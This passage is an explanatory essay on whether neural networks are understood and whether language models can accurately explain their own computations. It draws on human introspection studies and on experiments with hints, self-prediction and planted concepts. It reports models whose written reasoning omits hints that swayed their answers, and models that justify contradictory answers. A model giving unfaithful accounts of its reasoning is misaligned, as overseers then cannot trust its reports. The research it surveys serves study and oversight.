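These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because companies may benefit from making their products seem mysterious. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that talk of not understanding networks is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" and helps to sell AI. People designed and built the networks, they say, so people know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They add that networks may behave unpredictably, but so may pendulums and databases, which experts still understand.

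Guest and colleagues are right that builders know a great deal, and that a system can be understood without being predictable, as the contrarian programs in the proofs about prediction show. But the disagreement is about Marr's middle level, the procedure a network uses, and Gyges agrees that people mostly don't know what procedures networks learn in training.

Modular addition shows why knowing the other two levels isn't enough. Nanda and colleagues knew their network's structure, purpose and target function before they looked inside, but they still had to discover the circles. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition average the two points on the circle, rather than adding their angles, and work out the answer from where the average falls. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can determine which procedure it learns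 from the same examples. So two networks can share all the facts that Guest and colleagues list but work differently, and somebody has to look inside to tell them apart.

Using "understanding" only for what the builders know in advance would settle the argument about the word, but it would not help a bank find out whether its model refuses loans for a bad reason.

Gyges suspects that some networks may never have a satisfying explanation. If training made a large network perfectly efficient, no account of it could be shorter than the network itself. This is close to von Neumann's conjecture about the visual brain. The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the broadest version of this idea, since a page of trigonometry describes almost everything it does. But before it learned that method, it memorised its examples, and a memorised list may have no shorter description than the list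 itself. A language model probably contains both general procedures and millions of separate facts. Researchers could explain how it looks up a state's capital without explaining why the capital of Texas is Austin.

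## Experiments that ask a system to explain itself

Researchers can spend hours tracing how a model answers a short prompt, while asking the model to explain its answer takes seconds. But the explanation is useful only if it is accurate. A model's training text is full of human explanations, so it can produce a convincing one without any access to its own workings. Psychologists had found the same problem decades earlier in people's explanations of themselves.

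### How well people explain themselves

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study they describe, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

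The shoppers may not have been entirely wrong about their reasons. Someone who looks from left to right and keeps the latest pair unless it seems worse will usually choose a pair on the right, and may honestly report that its fabric seemed good. But Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants, and an explanation that an outsider can guess equally well is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

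In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials they used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, sometimes praising details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found very few differences.

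Split-brain patients are an even clearer case. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy, and in most of them only the left half could produce speech. In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a test in which the left half of a patient's brain received an image of a chicken's claw and the right half received an image of a snowy scene. When the patient, P.S., chose matching pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The half that produced his speech had no information about the snow. When asked why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

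All these people had general intelligence, so it can't require the ability to explain one's own choices correctly. People can still explain much of what they do correctly, such as the steps of a long division, which they work through consciously.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Language models make similar mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59:

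1. One group of features estimates the total as somewhere near 92.
2. Another group works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to work out its own way of doing sums.

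A system's answer and its explanation come from separate computations. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, nothing guarantees that the explanation uses whatever drove the answer.

An explanation can also sound insightful without being very useful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the right answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six when it judged texts independently. It may have been right about its stereotyping, but anyone who had read its answers could have reached the same conclusion.

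### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning includes what actually influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
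4. They check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a less obvious hint from 2023, in which the right answer to every example in the prompt was the first option. Models then favoured the first option on new questions too.

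The test shows that the written reasoning left out a cause, but not why. The model may have lacked information about the hint's effect when it wrote the reasoning, or it may have had that information and left it out, perhaps because training favoured reasoning that looks like a proper solution.

Models also leave out the causes of their answers when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two opposite questions and justified it with a different argument each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it.

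Larger models seem to be better at identifying what matters to their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But the larger models' edits also matched people's reasons more closely. Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a film review would change almost anyone's verdict, so some of the improvement may come from larger models understanding texts better rather than understanding themselves better.

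### Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested models' self-knowledge using Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outsider. They asked models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would say "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers trained Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour, trained GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama, and tested both on new tasks.

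Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own behaviour (49.4 per cent) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o's (36.6 per cent). When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4 against 21.7 per cent), although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

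Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a challenge from the user would sway Llama, which is a more practical question. Llama's predictions were right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 76.5 per cent. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out its short reply internally and then identifies the second letter. If so, it can predict its reply without necessarily being able to explain why it would give it.

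Another explanation doesn't involve introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that two models with different training may each predict the other poorly simply because they are different. Having each model predict the other doesn't rule this out.

Models apparently can't detect their own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice of each token. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did. That makes sense, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can only infer it from the text.

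### Planting a concept in a model

No psychologist can put a chosen thought directly into a person's brain and ask whether they notice. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did something close to this with Anthropic's models:

1. He recorded a model's activity as it processed a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a vector that stands for bread.
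2. He told the model that researchers could plant "thoughts" in its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. In some trials he added the vector to the activity in one layer. In control trials he added nothing.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported a planted thought before it mentioned the word, and then named the concept correctly.

The last rule stops a model from working out the concept by reading its own reply. With concepts planted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 control trials, and planted concepts didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

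Most trials still failed. After Lindsey planted "ocean", for example, the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean was calm. He told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because the model had never encountered such a task in training.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. The models noticed planted concepts much more often than they could name them, and 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Even some of the correct names may not involve self-knowledge, because planting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread".

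*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports lower rates for Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google:

| Model | Noticed a concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
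| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The control groups are small. A model that gave false alarms 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 4 per cent chance of giving none in 30 trials. A planted concept can also cause other strange answers. At one setting, Qwen answered in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported noticing a planted thought more often, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

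Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested what the models were detecting by adding trials in which they left the network unaltered and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported a planted thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell an altered prompt from an altered network. The models may have been reacting to anything unusual rather than monitoring their own activity.

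Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Claude Opus 4.1, because only Anthropic can alter its internal activity. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept he had planted while they read it. This is some evidence that they can distinguish planted concepts from text, though the task was different.

### Missing access or missing training

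These failures have two main explanations. A model may have no access to the relevant activity when it describes itself, or it may have access but never have learned to report it. Ordinary training does little to teach models to report it accurately, because the people who rate their answers can't see this activity and can only reward accounts that sound right. Developers may also train models to deny having thoughts.

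A transformer has some access to its earlier activity when it writes an explanation, because attention can draw on what it computed for previous tokens. But each layer can only read earlier activity from the same depth, so the final layers' results reach the next step mainly through the token they produced.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that information missing from a model's reports can still be present where the model forms its answer, and that training can improve the reports, which suggests that access is not the problem. He altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Given one altered run and one normal run, their reports would identify the altered one 50.07 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In the two models where he tried it, a linear probe detected the change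 with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, and it made no errors on new cases when it read the last layer before the answer. A model that he trained to report such changes correctly classified 100 altered runs and 100 normal ones, even though the alterations were of kinds it had not met in training.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked the gap between what a probe could detect in a model's activity and what the model could report as it trained. They disturbed the activity of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, the probe found the right sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model scored 11.1 per cent, the score expected from guessing. By the end of its basic training on text, the model scored 89.6 per cent, though nobody had taught it this task.

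The disturbance in that experiment was four times as large as the model's normal activity, and a probe could locate it better than chance even in an untrained network. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed a later layer, the finished model's score fell to 37.7 per cent. Success with such an obvious signal is weak evidence about whether a model could report the steps of a long argument.

Training can also suppress reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment that removed the activity Gemma 3 uses to refuse requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained a single fixed vector and added it to the model's activity. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms.

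Singh and colleagues warn that training may give a model a new, specialised mechanism instead of revealing an ability it already had. That could be true of Ferrara's trained model. It is less plausible for the fixed vector. The vector is the same in every trial, so it can't carry information about whether a concept is present, and that information must already have been in the network.

These experiments favour missing training as the reason models fail to report planted disturbances. In another example, from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state that represents pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and training could teach the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model hardly ever reported the state more often than in matched control trials. Temperature, by contrast, is a case of missing access. For ordinary reasoning, such as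 Claude's addition, no experiment has yet distinguished between missing training and missing access.

### Training models to explain themselves

To train accurate explanations, researchers need to know the right answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got it by experiment. They gave the model Qwen3-8B a question with a hint, removed the hint, and recorded whether and how its answer changed. Then they trained models to predict the result. In a second task, the models had to predict what would happen if the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal activity. These are the shares of completely correct predictions about Qwen:

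| Who predicts | Removing a hint | Replacing activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on facts about Qwen | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, trained on the same facts | 83.4% | 64.0% |

An outsider could achieve most of the improvement, but Qwen kept an advantage. Some of that advantage may come from similarity between the explainer and the model being explained, rather than from a model's access to itself. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B, its close relative Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse.

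A model trained to explain itself might only memorise a description of how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on explanations of its original behaviour. The training slightly changed how the model behaved, so some of those explanations became wrong. Although the model had trained only on explanations of its old behaviour, its own explanations favoured the new behaviour in 79, 82 and 63 per cent of cases on three sets of tasks, counting only cases where the two behaviours called for different explanations.

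On one of those tasks, the researchers also swapped in activity from other prompts. Swaps that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This is the best evidence so far that a model's explanation can share internal steps with its answer. The result depended on also training the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that training, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

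The explanations in these experiments are narrow. "My answer would change without the hint" identifies the hint as a cause but doesn't explain how it affected the answer. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that rewards explanations for helping someone predict what a model will do. By that standard, "I refuse any request containing the word 'bomb'" is a good explanation if it is true, even though it describes no internal steps.

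Richer descriptions are less reliable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a system that turns a model's activity into free-form text. When the system named words as part of the model's input, it was right 44 to 63 per cent of the time. A probe that found as many of the input words was right about 80 per cent of the time. Making part of the system larger and rewarding it for true statements did not raise its accuracy to the probe's level.

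Self-explanation could still save a lot of work. In Li and colleagues' feature experiments, Llama reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance with 0.8 per cent of the training examples. Researchers might explain a small part of a model themselves, train the model to describe the rest, and spot-check its descriptions. They could do this only for computations they know how to test, which don't yet include the search for a major mathematical proof.
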